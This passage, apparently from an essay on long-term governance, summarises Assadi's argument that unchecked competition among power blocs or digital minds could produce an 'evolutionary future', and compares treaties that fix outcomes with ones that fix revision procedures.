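A pact that allows mutual release lasts only while at least one member wants to keep it. Suppose a pact has two members, and in each century each independently has a 10 per cent chance of coming to prefer freedom, with neither changing back. After a thousand years, there would be a 42 per cent chance that both wanted to end the pact. If the same events tended to change both their minds, they would be more likely to agree sooner. An irrevocable pact removes this way out, so its founders' mistakes would last too.

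### When competition chooses the future

People may not choose freely in a world without fixed agreements, even though these objections might seem to favour flexibility. Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition leads to an outcome that almost nobody would have chosen. An unpopular compromise is not an evolutionary future. For example, the treaty that gives C only 4 is a chosen future in his sense, because the main powers could have agreed to it in advance.

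His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were less well fed than hunter-gatherers and had more disease, but farming fed more people from the same land. When the two fought over territory, the farmers tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers died, moved away or took up farming themselves. Even if most of them would have preferred the old life, they had no way to agree to keep it.

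Similar pressure could act much faster on digital minds. Suppose that one digital worker in a hundred cares only about work, and that such workers multiply 1 per cent faster than the others each time employers copy their staff. They would become the majority after about 460 rounds, which would take less than 40 years if employers made copies every month. Assadi also mentions Nick Bostrom's more extreme possibility that digital minds lose consciousness altogether because consciousness does not help them compete. In space, settlers who used resources for other purposes might gradually lose out to those who used them only to expand further.

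Competition could decide the future in two ways. It might lead to a way of life that nobody can abandon without losing to rivals. Or it might change people's values, so that if they later gained the power to choose, they would choose something their ancestors would have rejected.

People in rich countries may underestimate the danger because their wealth lets them keep many customs that give them no competitive advantage. Assadi doubts that this will last. Growth in income per person must stop eventually, and population could then grow until most people lived near subsistence. Technology also changes so quickly now that competition has little time to eliminate inefficient customs before conditions change. At technological maturity, it would have enough time. So technological maturity, which would help a dominant bloc keep control, could make things worse for two blocs that were still competing.

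Assadi identifies three things that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that win competitions but nobody wants. Strong coordination among many states could do the same. Or defenders could have such a large advantage that a society could ignore its rivals, as the Andaman Islanders could keep their way of life until sailors could reach them.

A dominant bloc could act as a world government, and a grand coalition could coordinate its members. Two rival blocs would have to rely on defence. If they could not defend themselves, permanent alliances could make matters worse, because each member would be tied to one side of a race and unable to leave.

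If competition is certain to decide the future when all three safeguards are missing, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given that) × P(no strong defence, given both).

For example, if these probabilities were 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the chance of an evolutionary future would be at least 21 per cent. If there were also a 10 per cent chance that humanity went extinct or lost control to AI first, the figure would fall to about 19 per cent. Assadi does not defend any particular numbers, but argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the safeguards will exist.

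However, groups with any values might compete hard for as long as they had to, then pursue what they cared about once they were safe. Finnveden and colleagues add that if AI systems could pursue every goal equally well, competition would no longer favour some values over others. It would then affect how people behaved during the contest more than what they wanted afterwards. But this strategy requires groups to remember their original aims through a long struggle and to be willing to give up present comforts for a distant reward.

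Assadi leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be, and warns that preventing it could be worse, because a world government strong enough to stop competition could also become a permanent tyranny. He thinks coordination among several states may be more promising.

### Fixing a procedure instead of a result

A treaty that fixed only how its members may change their arrangements could prevent both uncontrolled competition and permanent mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might resist every source of change except those its founders endorsed, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

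Whether a permanent alliance locks in an outcome depends on how its members can change the shares. Suppose A, B and C sign a treaty that nobody can leave and that splits 100 equally, but a majority can redivide the 100 each year. Any two can vote themselves 50 each and leave the third with nothing, so the bidding that made the original alliances unstable starts again inside the treaty. If every change needs unanimous consent, the bidding stops, but the original shares can become as permanent as if the treaty had fixed them for ever.

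With only three powers, there is no voting rule between a majority and unanimity, so they would have to limit what a majority can change. They could guarantee each power 25 and vote only on the remaining 25. Two powers could then combine to take 37½ each, but the third would still have 25. This guarantee makes alliances within the treaty less profitable but still allows some adjustment.

They could also take turns. Assadi describes how, in the 1970s, licensed fishers in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and then each moved along one spot every day, so nobody kept the best spot for long. The fishers enforced the rule themselves. If A, B and C rotated the shares of 48, 48 and 4 each year, each would average 33⅓. But two powers with 48 each might be able to use one good year to end the rotation, whereas a good day's catch did not enable a fisher to seize the harbour.

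Whether a procedure for revising the terms is better than permanent terms depends on how likely somebody is to capture it. Suppose the right terms are worth 100, the wrong ones 40, and terms imposed by whoever captures the procedure nothing. If the founders have a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly, permanent terms are worth 76 on average. If a later generation would choose correctly 90 per cent of the time, a procedure that nobody can capture is worth 94 on average. Permanent terms are better if the chance of capture is above about 19 per cent.

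A procedure also needs enforcement. If A expects to lose the next vote, it has the same reason to ignore the result as it would to break a fixed division. The machines protecting the procedure would therefore need about as much power as machines protecting permanent terms, and a flaw in their instructions could be just as hard to correct.
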